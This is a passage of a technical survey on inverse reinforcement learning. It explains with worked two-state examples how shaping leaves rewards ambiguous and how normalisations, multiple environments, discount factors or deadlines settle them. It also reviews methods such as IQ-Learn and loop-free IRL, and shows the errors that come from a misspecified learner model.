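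The check uses neither the dynamics nor γ, so the result is little more than behavioural cloning. Under any dynamics, every state is worth zero to an agent that maximises this reward plus entropy, so the agent has no reason to plan and copies π. In the two-state world, the soft-optimal expert stays in A 41% of the time. After the earlier swap of the two actions in A, an agent with the log-policy reward still chooses "stay" 41% of the time, as a clone would. That action now leads to B, so the agent goes to B 41% of the time, when it would go 59% of the time under the true reward.

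If the dynamics don't change, the log-policy can also be used to compare policies. It differs from the true reward only by shaping, which shifts the value of every policy by the same amount. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut, 2025) uses this to prove that the log-policy gives the correct difference in value between any two policies. Starting in A, staying there forever is worth −1.765 under the log-policy, while moving to B and staying there is worth −0.765. The true values are 0 and 1, so the difference is 1 under both rewards. An observer can use such comparisons to improve on the expert, but only in the expert's environment and with the expert's γ.

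### Choosing one reward by classification and regression

To get a reward that still works when the dynamics change, the observer has to add an assumption. Van der Laan and colleagues use a normalisation of the form

Σₐ μ(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s),

where the observer chooses the reference policy μ and knows the function g. For example, if buying nothing earns nothing, μ always buys nothing and g is zero. Shaping has one free number per state and the normalisation supplies one equation per state, so exactly one compatible reward remains.

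Finding it takes one linear equation:

**Q(s,a) = α ln π(a|s) − g(s) + γ E[ Q(s',a') ], with a' drawn from μ.**

This is the ordinary Bellman equation for μ, with α ln π − g as the reward. It has no entropy term and no maximum over actions. If V(s) is the average of Q(s,a) under μ, the normalised reward is

r(s,a) = g(s) + Q(s,a) − V(s).

Substituting the equation for Q turns this into α ln π(a|s) − V(s) + γ E[V(s')], the log-policy plus a shaping term. The whole expression averages to g(s) under μ, as required.

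The observer can do all of this with standard supervised learning. A classifier that predicts the action from the state gives ln π. A regression on the state and action then predicts the right-hand side of the equation, which is computed from the recorded next state and the previous estimate of Q. Each repetition of the regression multiplies the remaining error by γ, so the number of repetitions only needs to grow logarithmically with the sample size. Random transitions don't cause double-sampling bias, because the sampled next state affects only the regression target.

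In the two-state world, moving earns nothing, so a normalisation that sets the reward for moving to zero recovers the true rewards. Another common normalisation makes the rewards in each state average to zero. The true rewards meet this condition in A but not in B, where they average 0.5.

| | True reward | Log-policy | Moving earns 0 | Average is 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, stay | 0 | −0.88 | 0 | −0.125 |
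| A, move | 0 | −0.53 | 0 | 0.125 |
| B, stay | 1 | −0.23 | 1 | 0.625 |
| B, move | 0 | −1.58 | 0 | −0.625 |
| Goes from A to B after the swap | 59% | 41% | 59% | 46% |

All four rewards explain the expert perfectly, so the data can't show which normalisation is right.

### How much data the reference action needs

The normalisation also affects how errors in the cloned policy spread. Van der Laan and colleagues bound the typical error in the reward by

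√C · [ regression error + ( 1 + γ√(C·C′)/(1−γ) ) · error in the log-policy ].

C is the largest value of Σₐ μ(a|s)²/π(a|s) in any state, and C′ measures how well the data cover the states μ would visit. If μ always takes one action and the expert takes it with probability p, then C = 1/p. With γ = 0.9 and C′ = 1, the bound multiplies errors in the log-policy by 47 if p is 20%, and by 910 if p is 1%. An action the expert rarely takes is therefore a poor reference, even if its reward is known with certainty.

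The safest reference is the expert's own policy, which has C = 1 and a multiplier of 10. But then the observer has to know g, the expert's average reward in each state. Van der Laan and colleagues propose estimating g from a second data set that records states and outcomes but not actions. They tested this in a simulation with 20 actions and 2,500 expert trajectories of ten steps. The comparison method, DeepPQR (2020), also assumes an action with zero reward, but learns that action's value only from the transitions where the expert took it.

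| Method | Mean squared error of the reward |
| --- | --- |
| DeepPQR | 2.25 |
| Classification and regression, one action set to 0 | 0.44 |
| The same, with g from 100 outcome trajectories | 0.45 |
| The same, with g from 5,000 outcome trajectories | 0.21 |
| The same, given the true π and g | 0.10 |

In another test, with five actions and 1,000 trajectories, DeepPQR had an error of 0.79. Classification and regression reduced it to 0.63 with the same AIRL policy estimate, and to 0.37 with a cloned policy. More than half of the reduction came from replacing AIRL with cloning.

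The test also gives an error of 1.17 for maximum-entropy IRL and 3.40 for the log-policy, but these two figures are misleading. The researchers scored a Q-function as if it were a reward in one case, and left the log-policy in the wrong normalisation in the other. (An earlier version of the paper reports grid-world tests, but its text and table disagree. For a nonlinear reward, the method's correlation with the truth is 0.73 in the text and 0.98 in the table.)

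### The same model in economics

Economists call the same model dynamic discrete choice. Each option's reward includes a random shock that the person choosing can see and the analyst can't. The person picks the option with the highest sum of reward and expected future value. If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are the same softmax as in maximum-entropy IRL. John Rust used such a model in 1987 to study when a bus company replaced its engines. In 1993 Hotz and Miller showed that the differences between the options' long-run values can be recovered from the choice probabilities, which is the same information the log-policy contains. Recent work such as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) brings the two fields together.

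Economic studies usually report margins of error, which flexible IRL methods generally lack. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show how to compute them. Suppose the observer wants the value of some policy η under the log-policy reward, with α = 1. The simple estimate plugs in the cloned policy π̂ and an estimate of Q. The corrected estimate adds the average, over all recorded transitions, of

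ρ(s) { w [ ln π̂(a|s) + γV(s') − Q(s,a) ] + w − 1 }, with w = η(a|s)/π̂(a|s).

Here ρ(s) measures how much more often η would visit the state than it appears in the data. The term in square brackets corrects errors in Q, and w − 1 corrects errors in the log-policy. Suppose η always takes an action that the expert takes 20% of the time, but the clone assigns it a probability of 18%. The estimated log-probability is then 0.105 too low. Averaged over the expert's choices, w − 1 is 0.2/0.18 − 1 = 0.111, which reduces the error to 0.006.

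The corrected estimate is normally distributed in large samples, so a standard 95% interval is valid. The theory assumes that the clone's error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the sample size, and that every action has at least some minimum probability. In simulations with a sample of 10,000, the correction cut the bias for a fixed policy from 0.082 to 0.014, and the intervals contained the true value 97% of the time. With a sample of 2,500, the intervals for an agent that adapts to a smaller set of options contained the true value 90% of the time.

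### Two applications with real choices

The first application covers 731 episodes of illness in a 1987 American survey. Each day, an employed person decided whether to go to work and whether to see a doctor. Van der Laan and colleagues estimated what would happen if nobody could see a doctor in the first three days. With γ = 0.9 per day, expected discounted visits would fall by 0.225 per episode (95% interval 0.198 to 0.251). The second application follows 2,104 couples' choices about contraception. Removing sterilisation as an option would change expected discounted births by only −0.006 (−0.018 to 0.006), mainly because most couples who would have chosen it would switch to temporary methods.

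Removing an option raises the estimated value in both cases, by 0.38 for the patients and 0.35 for the couples. But this value includes only reward, while people in the model maximise reward plus entropy, or reward plus shocks. Losing an option can never raise that total, so the higher value doesn't mean that people are better off. For example, in a single choice between rewards of 1 and 0 at α = 1, a softmax chooser gets an average reward of 0.73 and an entropy bonus of 0.58, for a total of 1.31. Removing the worse option raises the reward to 1 but eliminates the entropy bonus, so the total falls to 1.

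The estimates of single rewards depend heavily on γ. Van der Laan and colleagues set the reward for working without seeing a doctor to zero. The estimated reward for staying at home without seeing a doctor, on the first day of illness, was then:

| γ | Estimate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 0.18 | −0.08 to 0.43 |
| 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.15 to 0.77 |
| 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.35 to 1.37 |

Each interval is conditional on its γ and on the normalisation, so none of them covers uncertainty about either. The normalisation is doubtful here, since working on the first day of a bad flu is probably worse than working with a mild cold.

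### The smallest compatible reward

An observer who doesn't know the reward of any action can choose by a mathematical criterion instead. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, take the compatible reward with the smallest mean square. They choose the function f that minimises

E[ ( α ln π(a|s) + f(s) − γ E[f(s')] )² ],

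where the outer average runs over the states and actions that the expert visits in the long run. The quantity being squared, at the best f, is the least-squares reward.

There is only one such reward because no shaping function except zero gives zero shaping. Write ‖f‖ for the root mean square of f. Averaging over next states can't increase it, and in the long run the next states have the same distribution as the current ones. So

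‖f − γ E[f(s')]‖ ≥ ‖f‖ − γ‖f‖ = (1−γ)‖f‖,

which is positive unless f is zero. The loss is therefore a strictly convex quadratic in f, with a single minimum.

For the expert in the two-state world, the least-squares reward is −0.45 for staying and −0.26 for moving in A, and 0.36 for staying and −0.83 for moving in B. Its mean square is 0.21, compared with 0.59 for the true reward, so the criterion selects it over the true reward. After the swap in A, an agent with this reward goes to B 49% of the time instead of 59%. The least-squares reward is well defined, but the observer has no reason to think that it represents what the expert wants.

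What it does offer is stability. The least-squares reward is what remains of the log-policy after an orthogonal projection removes everything that shaping could produce. A projection never makes an error larger, so the root-mean-square error in the reward is at most α times the error in the log-policy, with no factor of 1/(1−γ). Belomestny and colleagues combine this with a bound for cloning from a single long trajectory. If the state has d dimensions and the soft Q-function has smoothness β (roughly, the number of derivatives it has), the squared error falls with the number of observations N as

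N^( −2β/(2β+d) ),

apart from logarithmic factors. With four dimensions and β = 2, halving the typical error takes about 16 times as much data. They also prove that no method can beat this rate when the shaping function is fixed in advance. This isn't quite the same problem, because the shaping in the least-squares reward depends on the policy.

The projection requires knowing the dynamics and how often the expert visits each state. Without them, the observer faces the double-sampling problem again, because the loss squares an average over next states. Belomestny and colleagues solve this by updating two sets of estimates together on a second trajectory, with a fast-changing set that tracks the averages and a slow-changing set that tracks f. Their error bound for this version includes the cloning error multiplied by 1/(1−γ)⁴, which is 10,000 at γ = 0.9, so the guarantee of stability largely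 disappears. The paper has no experiments to show whether the method does better in practice.

### IQ-Learn

An older method, IQ-Learn (2021), combines cloning and the choice of a reward in a single step. It searches over soft Q-functions, since each one determines both a policy π_Q, its softmax, and a reward,

r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[ V_Q(s') ], with V_Q(s) = α ln Σₐ exp( Q(s,a)/α ).

In its common form, IQ-Learn maximises the expert's reward minus the soft value of the starting state, with a penalty on squared rewards. The values cancel along the expert's path, as they did in the likelihood for the fitting loop, and the objective becomes

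E_expert[ α ln π_Q(a|s) − c · r_Q(s,a)² ].

The first term is behavioural cloning. The second penalises large rewards, much like the least-squares criterion. As c goes to zero, IQ-Learn first matches the policy and then picks the smallest reward that fits it.

With a larger c, the penalty also distorts the policy. In an example with one state, two actions, γ = 0 and α = 1, the expert takes the better action 73% of the time because its reward is higher by 1. At c = ¼ and with unlimited data, IQ-Learn finds a reward difference of 0.68 and a policy that takes the better action only 66% of the time. Cloning the expert first and then choosing the reward avoids this error. IQ-Learn can work from recorded data alone, but if transitions are random, squaring a reward computed from one next state reintroduces the double-sampling bias.

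### Recovering values without a loop

*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* separates the steps again and extends them to continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints. It starts with a diffusion policy, a model that learns to turn random noise into expert-like actions. Training such a model gives the gradient of ln π(a|s) with respect to the action, which for a soft-optimal expert equals the gradient of Q(s,a)/α. The method then proceeds in three stages:

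1. Fit a network Q̂ to these gradients. This determines Q except for an unknown offset b(s) in each state. Then fit the soft value V̂ to Q̂.
2. Choose b(s) to make the implied reward, Q̂(s,a) + b(s) − γ[V̂(s') + b(s')], as small as possible in mean square. Then fit the soft value again.
3. Fit a reward network to the resulting values of Q(s,a) − γV(s').

The second stage uses nearly the same criterion as the least-squares reward, but it computes the square from single next states and so has the double-sampling bias. It also adds a small penalty on b. It sets Q to zero in absorbing states, which deals with the problem suspected in the Hopper experiment.

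The first stage also requires each expert action to outscore slightly altered versions of it by a fixed margin. This requirement doesn't follow from the maximum-entropy model, in which an expert often takes an action slightly worse than its neighbours. The requirement probably makes the recovered reward too sharply peaked around the recorded actions.

The experiments covered three mazes, a simulated kitchen, a robot hand holding a pen, and a block-pushing task. The table gives average correlations with the true reward over all six tasks, and running times for the kitchen task only. DRAIL, which uses a diffusion model inside a GAIL-style classifier, was the fastest competitor on the kitchen task.

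| Method | Correlation | Rank correlation | Hours (kitchen) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loop-free | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.9 |
| Maximum-likelihood IRL (Zeng and colleagues) | 0.69 | 0.72 | 18.4 |
| AIRL | 0.66 | 0.74 | 9.6 |
| DRAIL | 0.63 | 0.71 | 3.3 |
| IQ-Learn | 0.53 | 0.64 | 13.7 |

Including the time to train the diffusion policy, the loop-free method was 1.7 to 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competitor on each task. The correlations are weaker evidence, because shaping affects them here too. In the two-state world, the log-policy correlates with the true reward at 0.66 and the least-squares reward at 0.88, yet both explain the expert perfectly. Some of the gap between the methods could therefore come from how each one picks a reward rather than how well it learned the expert's preferences. Leaving out the offset b(s) made the results worse on the tasks tested, which fits this explanation.

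### What the observer has to know

These methods have different requirements, but all assume a soft-optimal expert, and none can learn the value of an action that never appears in the data.

| Method | Actions in the data | Next states | γ | α |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log-policy | every action of interest | no | no | sets the scale |
| Classification and regression | the same, especially the reference actions | yes | yes | sets the scale if g = 0 |
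| Least-squares reward | every action, with some minimum probability | yes | yes | sets the scale |
| IQ-Learn | every action of interest | yes | yes | sets the scale and alters the effect of the penalty |
| Loop-free | expert actions, plus a recorded data set of, for example, random actions | yes | yes | mostly sets the scale |

The loop-free method doesn't interact with the environment during training, but someone must already have tried the random actions there and recorded the results.

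A wrong temperature does more damage when g is not zero, because g is in the units of the true reward while α ln π scales with the assumed α. In the two-state world, suppose the observer correctly sets the average reward to 0 in A and 0.5 in B, but assumes α = 2 instead of 1. The recovered rewards are −0.125 for staying and 0.125 for moving in A, and 1.625 for staying and −0.625 for moving in B. These are the true rewards doubled, plus a shaping term. The shaping does no harm under the original dynamics, but after the swap in A, the agent would again get 0.25 more for "move", the action that now keeps it away from B.

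## Which further observations would settle the reward

An observer who knows an agent's policy exactly still has many rewards to choose from. For a finished expert, Cao and colleagues describe all of them. Take a soft-optimal policy π, with known dynamics, γ and α, and pick any function v that assigns a number to each state. Exactly one reward then makes π soft-optimal and gives every state the soft value v(s):

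**r(s,a) = α ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[ v(s') ].**

To check this, substitute the reward into the soft Bellman equation for the best policy. The soft Q-value of an action is r(s,a) + γ E[v(s')], which equals α ln π(a|s) + v(s). The soft value of the state is therefore

α ln Σₐ π(a|s) exp( v(s)/α ) = v(s),

because the probabilities sum to one. The equation has only one solution, so v is the soft value, and the softmax of these Q-values is π.

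Cao and colleagues also give a simple count. With n states and k actions there are nk unknown rewards. A policy supplies k − 1 independent probabilities in each state, or n(k − 1) in all. That leaves n free numbers, which are the values v(s). (If the expert has no chance of reaching some state-action pairs, the rewards there are free as well, as *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out.)

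In the two-state world, the soft-optimal expert moves out of A 59% of the time and stays in B 79% of the time. An observer could assume that the expert values A at 5 and B at 0. The formula then gives rewards of 1.62 for staying and 4.47 for moving in A, and −0.23 for staying and −4.08 for moving in B. An agent with these rewards would behave exactly like the expert.

The set of rewards compatible with a learner's behaviour has the same form. After one exact improvement from π₁ to π₂, each compatible reward is the soft advantage of π₁ plus v(s) − γ E[v(s')], where v is the soft value of π₁.

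### Why more improvements don't help

Watching K improvements gives the observer K policy changes, with n(k − 1) numbers in each. These soon outnumber the nk rewards, but that alone does not guarantee that a long enough record would determine the rewards.

Observing later policies adds no information about the reward. Shaping leaves every soft improvement unchanged, whatever policy the learner starts from, so all the rewards compatible with the first improvement predict the same π₃ and the same policies after that. An observer who knew π₁ and π₂ exactly could therefore compute π₃ before the learner reached it.

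The loss Jacq and colleagues use for trajectories has the same limit. The observer can still move a shaping term from the separate functions fₖ into the common reward without changing the loss, however many improvements it covers.

More improvements do not determine the n free numbers, but they are still useful with real data. They average out noise and take the learner to states it had not visited. A π₃ that contradicts the prediction would also show that the observer has the wrong model of the learner.

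### Equally good rewards, different plans

The free numbers do no harm until the dynamics change. Here are the two rewards that the observer recovered from the first improvement in the two-state world:

| State and action | True reward | Soft advantage | r₁₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, stay | 0 | −0.818 | −0.822 |
| A, move | 0 | −0.568 | −0.484 |
| B, stay | 1 | −0.068 | −0.160 |
| B, move | 0 | −1.318 | −1.498 |

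After the earlier swap of the two actions in A, "stay" leads to B and "move" leaves the agent in A. A soft agent with the true reward then chooses "stay" 59% of the time, but one with the soft advantage as its reward chooses "move" 54% of the time. For the second agent, the higher value of B favours "stay" by 0.106, but the reward for "move" is still 0.250 higher, which leaves a net advantage of 0.144 for "move".

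The problem is clearer for an agent that ignores entropy. With the soft advantage, the agent goes to B, because going there and staying earns −0.886, while remaining in A earns −1.136. With r₁₂ the totals are −0.982 and −0.968, so it remains in A forever and earns 0 under the true reward instead of 1. The learner's behaviour gives no reason to prefer either recovered reward. A soft agent that believed A was worth 5 would now go to B about once in 900 choices.

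One response is to average over the compatible rewards, as *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) does. It lets the value of each state range over the same interval around zero, so the average value is zero in every state and the average reward is the log-policy. This minimises the average loss over the rewards in that set, but it doesn't solve the problem in the example, because without an entropy bonus the log-policy also keeps the agent in A (−1.07 against −1.11). Similarly, when Lazzati and Metelli reversed the arrow actions in a 10-by-10 grid, agents that planned with the average reward mostly tried to replay the expert's actions.

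### A second environment

Whether a change to the reward counts as shaping depends on the dynamics and the discount factor. A change that leaves behaviour the same in one environment will often alter it in another. Cao and colleagues prove that the policies of two agents with the same reward, acting in sufficiently different environments, determine that reward up to a constant.

For both agents to miss a change in the reward, it has to be shaping in both environments. That requires functions g and h with

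g(s) − γ₁ E₁[ g(s') ] = h(s) − γ₂ E₂[ h(s') ]

for every state and action. Constant functions always satisfy this, and they only add a constant to the reward. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the question into a test that a computer can run. Put the coefficients of g and h into a matrix with one row for each state-action pair and 2n columns. The reward is settled up to a constant if and only if the matrix has rank 2n − 1, meaning that constants are the only solution.

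Their theorem is about experts, but the test works for learners too, because one exact improvement leaves the same ambiguity as a finished policy. The swap that spoiled the transfer turns out to be a good second environment:

| State and action | Shaping in the original world | Shaping after the swap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, stay | ½ g(A) | h(A) − ½ h(B) |
| A, move | g(A) − ½ g(B) | ½ h(A) |
| B, stay | ½ g(B) | ½ h(B) |
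| B, move | g(B) − ½ g(A) | h(B) − ½ h(A) |

The rows for B require h to equal g. The rows for A then require g(A) = g(B), so the only solutions are constants and the rank is 3.

Suppose two learners with the same reward each make one improvement from the uniform policy, one in each world. The log-odds of moving in A become 0.25 in the original world and −0.25 after the swap. The log-odds of staying in B become 1.25 in both. Let x be how much more the reward pays for moving than for staying in A, and y how much more it pays for staying than for moving in B. Let d and d' be the difference V(B) − V(A) in the two worlds. Then

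x + ½d = 0.25 and x − ½d' = −0.25,

y + ½d = 1.25 and y + ½d' = 1.25.

The solution is x = 0, y = 1 and d = d' = ½. Substituting V(B) = V(A) + ½ into the formula for compatible rewards gives 0.182 for staying in B and −0.818 for everything else, plus a common constant. These rewards differ from the true ones only by a constant.

Rolland and colleagues ran the test on 100 pairs of randomly generated environments with 18 states and five actions, and found the required rank of 35 every time. In a 10-by-10 grid, they also recovered the true reward up to a constant from two experts whose moves went astray with different probabilities. Their theory assumes exact knowledge of the experts' policies, so these experiments check the algebra but don't show how well the method works with limited data.

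### How different the environments must be

An observer with limited data needs more than a pass on the rank test. Suppose that in the second world each action in A has the other action's result with probability p, instead of always. The rank is still 3 for any p above zero. Write ℓ for the log-odds of moving in A and m for the log-odds of staying in B, with a prime for the second world. Eliminating x, y and d from the four equations leaves

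d' = ( ℓ − ℓ' − m + m' ) / p.

Any error in the estimated log-odds is therefore divided by p. With 1,000 visits to each state in each world, this estimate of d' has a standard error of about 0.14 after a complete swap. At p = 0.05, the standard error is 2.8, compared with a true value of 0.5.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a more drastic example. They start with their expert in a world with states 0 and 1, where only one action, in state 0, has any effect, and that effect is small. They add a second expert with the same reward in another world, where the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does. The rank test passes because of the small effect in the first world, yet both experts are nearly optimal for the exact opposite of their reward.

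They propose measuring the angles between the two sets of shaping terms. The smallest angle is always zero, since both sets contain the constants, so the second smallest, θ, is the one that matters. If both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the recovered reward, the loss in any new environment is at most a constant times

ε̂ / sin²(θ/2).

For small angles, halving θ makes the bound four times as large. But with two actions, rewards of size up to 1, γ = 0.9 and α = 1, the constant contains a factor of about 2 × 10¹², so the bound is of little use for estimating the loss in practice.

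Their experiments agree with the direction of the bound. Two experts crossed a grid, one in a north wind and one in an east wind, and the observer received between a thousand and a million demonstrations from each. When stronger winds made the two environments more different, the recovered rewards were closer to the true one. They also worked better in a south wind and in a windless grid where the actions had been swapped.

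### Choosing where to watch

If demonstrations are harder to obtain than changes to the environment, the observer can choose which environment to watch the expert in. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) studies an observer with a fixed list of environments. The observer first watches the expert in each one, then picks the environment where the expert's behaviour should depend most on what is still uncertain about the reward.

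The analysis assumes that the reward is linear in known features. After the first phase, the bound on the loss in the listed environments falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The length of the list affects only the first phase. A new environment may also depend on features of the reward that none of the listed environments reveal, which adds an error that more demonstrations can't remove.

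One test used ten environments with 20 states and five actions. The observer saw 100 demonstrations, and the researchers measured the worst loss over 1,000 new environments. In the first column, the ten environments were about equally different from each other, and in the second, some were much more alike than others.

| Method | Worst loss × 100, evenly varied list | Worst loss × 100, unevenly varied list |
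| --- | --- | --- |
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a first phase | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Active choice helps most when the list is uneven, because cycling through it wastes demonstrations on near-duplicates. More surprisingly, in the last two rows, a reward recovered in a single environment did worse than a plain copy of the expert's policy, even though transfer is the usual argument for recovering a reward.

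The version that worked best skips the first phase, which the proof requires, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. It also did well in a second test with 100 random mazes. With 20 demonstrations it matched what taking turns achieved with 100 demonstrations. It often chose mazes whose goals were out of reach. A soft-optimal expert wanders at random in an open maze like that, which shows that all the squares it can reach are equally rewarding.

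### A second discount factor, or a deadline

The environment can also stay the same if the two agents have different discount factors. The simplest case is a learner with γ = 0, which optimises only the next reward. In the two-state world, its first improvement gives log-odds of 0 for moving in A and 1 for staying in B, which equal the differences in reward. A learner with γ = 0.5 has log-odds of 0.25 and 1.25. The extra 0.25 is half of V(B) − V(A), which was the missing number.

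Rolland and colleagues give a shorter rank test for this case. Their test subtracts the transition matrix of each other action from that of one chosen action and stacks the differences. The stacked matrix must have rank n − 1, which means that only constant functions of the state have the same expected value at the next step whatever the agent does. In the two-state world, the difference between "stay" and "move" has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so its rank is 1, as required.

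This is hard to use in practice because the observer has to know both discount factors, and the estimates from the patient survey depended heavily on the assumed γ.

A deadline can also settle the reward, with a single expert. Cao and colleagues study an expert with a fixed number of decisions, a reward that doesn't change over time and a final payoff that the observer knows. On the last decision the expert considers only the next reward and the payoff. One decision earlier it also considers which state it will be in for the last one. If the two-state expert has γ = 0.5 and no final payoff, its log-odds of moving in A are 0 on the last decision and 0.31 on the one before. The 0.31 is half the difference between ln(1 + e) and ln 2, the values of B and A with one decision left, so two decisions are enough here. In a deterministic world where the expert can stay in its starting state and reach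 every other state within d moves, d + 1 decisions are enough.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

An observer who has just one agent to watch can assume that the reward depends only on the state. Cao and colleagues give exact conditions for when this works. First, the policy has to be compatible with such a reward at all. For some function v, every action a and a fixed reference action a₀ must satisfy

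α [ ln π(a|s) − ln π(a₀|s) ] = γ { E[ v(s') | s, a ] − E[ v(s') | s, a₀ ] }

in every state. Second, the only functions with the same expected value at the next step under every action must be constants. As Rolland and colleagues note, this is the same condition as for two discount factors. If some other function had this property, shaping by it would add the same amount to every action in a state, and the reward would still depend only on the state.

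In deterministic worlds, the second condition is easy to check. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state. The reward is settled up to a constant if and only if a chain of links connects every pair of states.

They fail to do so for a robot on a chessboard that must step to a neighbouring square every turn. It can reach only white squares from a black one, and vice versa, so no link joins the two colours. With γ = 0.5, an observer could add 1 to the reward of every black square and subtract 2 from that of every white one. The discount shrinks each loss of 2 to 1, which cancels the gain of 1 from the step before, so the robot behaves as before. But if someone later lets the robot wait, the altered reward encourages it to stay on a black square. If the original robot could have bumped into a wall and stayed where it was, the links would have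 joined the colours.

With random transitions, links are not enough. Suppose a player repeats a game, and the state is the latest result. A bold move leads to a win or a draw with equal probability, and a careless move leads to a draw or a loss with equal probability. All three results are linked. But the player draws half the time either way, so the choice of moves reveals how much better a win is than a loss and nothing about the value of a draw. The link test becomes valid again if every state offers as many independent actions as possible next states. Here there are two actions and three results. (Fu and colleagues had published a similar result earlier, but Cao and colleagues point out that on some readings its conditions are too weak.)

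### What no agent's behaviour can show

An observer can't recover some parts of a reward, however many agents they watch. Suppose the state includes the weather, which the agents can't influence. Adding a bonus for sunny days doesn't change any agent's behaviour, whatever the climate. Rolland and colleagues prove that a variable of this kind always prevents full recovery of the reward.

The missing part may not matter, because an agent in a new climate can't influence the weather either and so behaves identically with or without the bonus. Rolland and colleagues give an exact condition for this kind of transfer. Every reward compatible with the observed experts leads to an optimal policy in a new environment if and only if watching another expert there would not narrow the set of compatible rewards.

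In a test on a grid where the state included the wind direction, the observer never recovered the full reward. But after four experts with different wind patterns, adding more experts did not narrow the set of possible rewards any further, and an agent trained on the recovered reward behaved optimally under a new wind pattern.

A second test used a model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. The model had 400 states, so the rank test required a rank of 799, but the two observed firms gave only 552. The recovered reward still predicted behaviour correctly at a much higher volatility. When the observer also knew that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, the data determined all three weights exactly. This removed even the usual ambiguity up to a constant, because no combination of these three quantities is constant.

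### When the observer has to pick one reward

Often the observer has no second environment to watch and can only adopt a normalisation, such as a reward of zero for doing nothing. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the observer then uses the normalised reward to plan in a new environment from recorded data.

Hao and colleagues solve the equations for both environments together, which cancels the effect of leftover fitting error to first order. The obvious method estimates the reward first and then treats it as correct when solving the new problem, so any fitting error goes straight into the new reward. Solving the equations together does not remove errors from having too little data about either environment's transitions.

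They compared the methods in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and eight combinations of treatments, using no treatment as the reference action. With 2,500 episodes from the original environment and 25,000 from the new one, solving the equations together cut the mean squared error of the new state values from 83.4 to 6.7. The resulting policy hardly improved, as its shortfall from the optimum fell only from 0.171 to 0.168. Both methods depend on the normalisation being right. If the true reward for giving no treatment varies from state to state, both can carry the wrong reward into the new environment, however much data the observer has.

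## When the observer has the wrong model of the agent

Every method so far uses a model of the agent to infer a reward from its behaviour, and in practice that model will be at least slightly wrong. A wrong temperature does little harm, but a wrong update rule can make the observer rank the worse of two actions above the better one.

An observer with the wrong model of the agent can still fit its behaviour well. Any policy that gives every action some probability is soft-optimal for some reward, and the observer can invert any two such policies as if one soft improvement connected them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes this point about experts that have finished learning. If the agent doesn't follow the assumed model, the recovered reward is still well defined, but it may not be the agent's own.

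### A wrong temperature

A wrong constant temperature only rescales the recovered reward, as shown in the exact case. In the grid-world test where Jacq and colleagues assumed a temperature of 0.7 instead of 0.3, the reward is scaled by 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.33.

An agent that trains on this reward at the true temperature will be too deterministic. In the two-state world, where the true temperature is 1, an observer making the same proportional error assumes 2.33. The recovered reward for staying in B is then 2.33 instead of 1, up to shaping. A soft-optimal agent with that reward moves out of A 74% of the time and stays in B 97% of the time, instead of the correct 59% and 79%. If the agent trains at the same wrong temperature, the two errors cancel and its policy is exactly right. Jacq and colleagues don't state which temperature they used to train the observer's final policy in the grid world, so it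 isn't clear whether the error affected that policy.

A wrong model of the agent can also affect guarantees that count reward and entropy together. In their work on choosing environments, Villin and colleagues assume a known temperature. If the assumed temperature is wrong, their bounds gain a term proportional to how suboptimal the expert is under the assumed model.

A temperature that changes during learning is a more serious problem. Suppose the learner's temperature is 1 for its first improvement and 0.5 for its second, but the observer assumes 1 for both. The observer then recovers the true reward from the first improvement and twice the true reward from the second, each with its own shaping, so no single reward fits both improvements.

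A compromise between the two can get trade-offs wrong, because different states supply data at different times. Suppose one preference is worth 1 and shows up only in a state the learner visits early, while another is worth 0.6 and shows up only in a state it visits late. The observer recovers 1 and 1.2, so an agent that uses these values to choose between the two preferences chooses the wrong one. The observer could instead fit a separate temperature for each improvement and fix one temperature to set the scale, much as LOGEL fits a separate learning rate for each step. This works only if the improvements have enough states in common.

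### A wrong update rule

Soft policy improvement forgets the old policy's habits. The old policy affects the Q-values, but once those are known, the new policy doesn't depend on how often the learner used to take each action. Many learners change more cautiously. If a learner maximises its expected Q-value minus α times the KL divergence from its old policy, its new policy is

π₂(a|s) ∝ π₁(a|s) exp( Q₁(s,a)/α ).

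A learner faces a single choice between two actions with rewards of 1 and 0, with α = 1. It starts out taking the better action 20% of the time. One cautious update raises this to 40.5%. An observer who mistakes the update for a soft improvement uses the log of the new policy, ln π₂, as the reward.

| | Better action | Worse action | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True reward | 1 | 0 | 1 |
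| π₁ | 0.2 | 0.8 | |
| π₂ | 0.405 | 0.595 | |
| Soft inversion, ln π₂ | −0.905 | −0.519 | −0.386 |
| Log-ratio, ln(π₂/π₁) | 0.705 | −0.295 | 1 |

The soft inversion ranks the worse action first, although the learner has just doubled its use of the better one. The observer mistakes the old log-odds, ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.386, for part of the reward. The log-ratio removes this error and recovers the difference of 1 exactly.

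With several states, the log-ratio takes the place of ln π₂ in the earlier derivation. If the learner's Q-values include the entropy bonus, the result is

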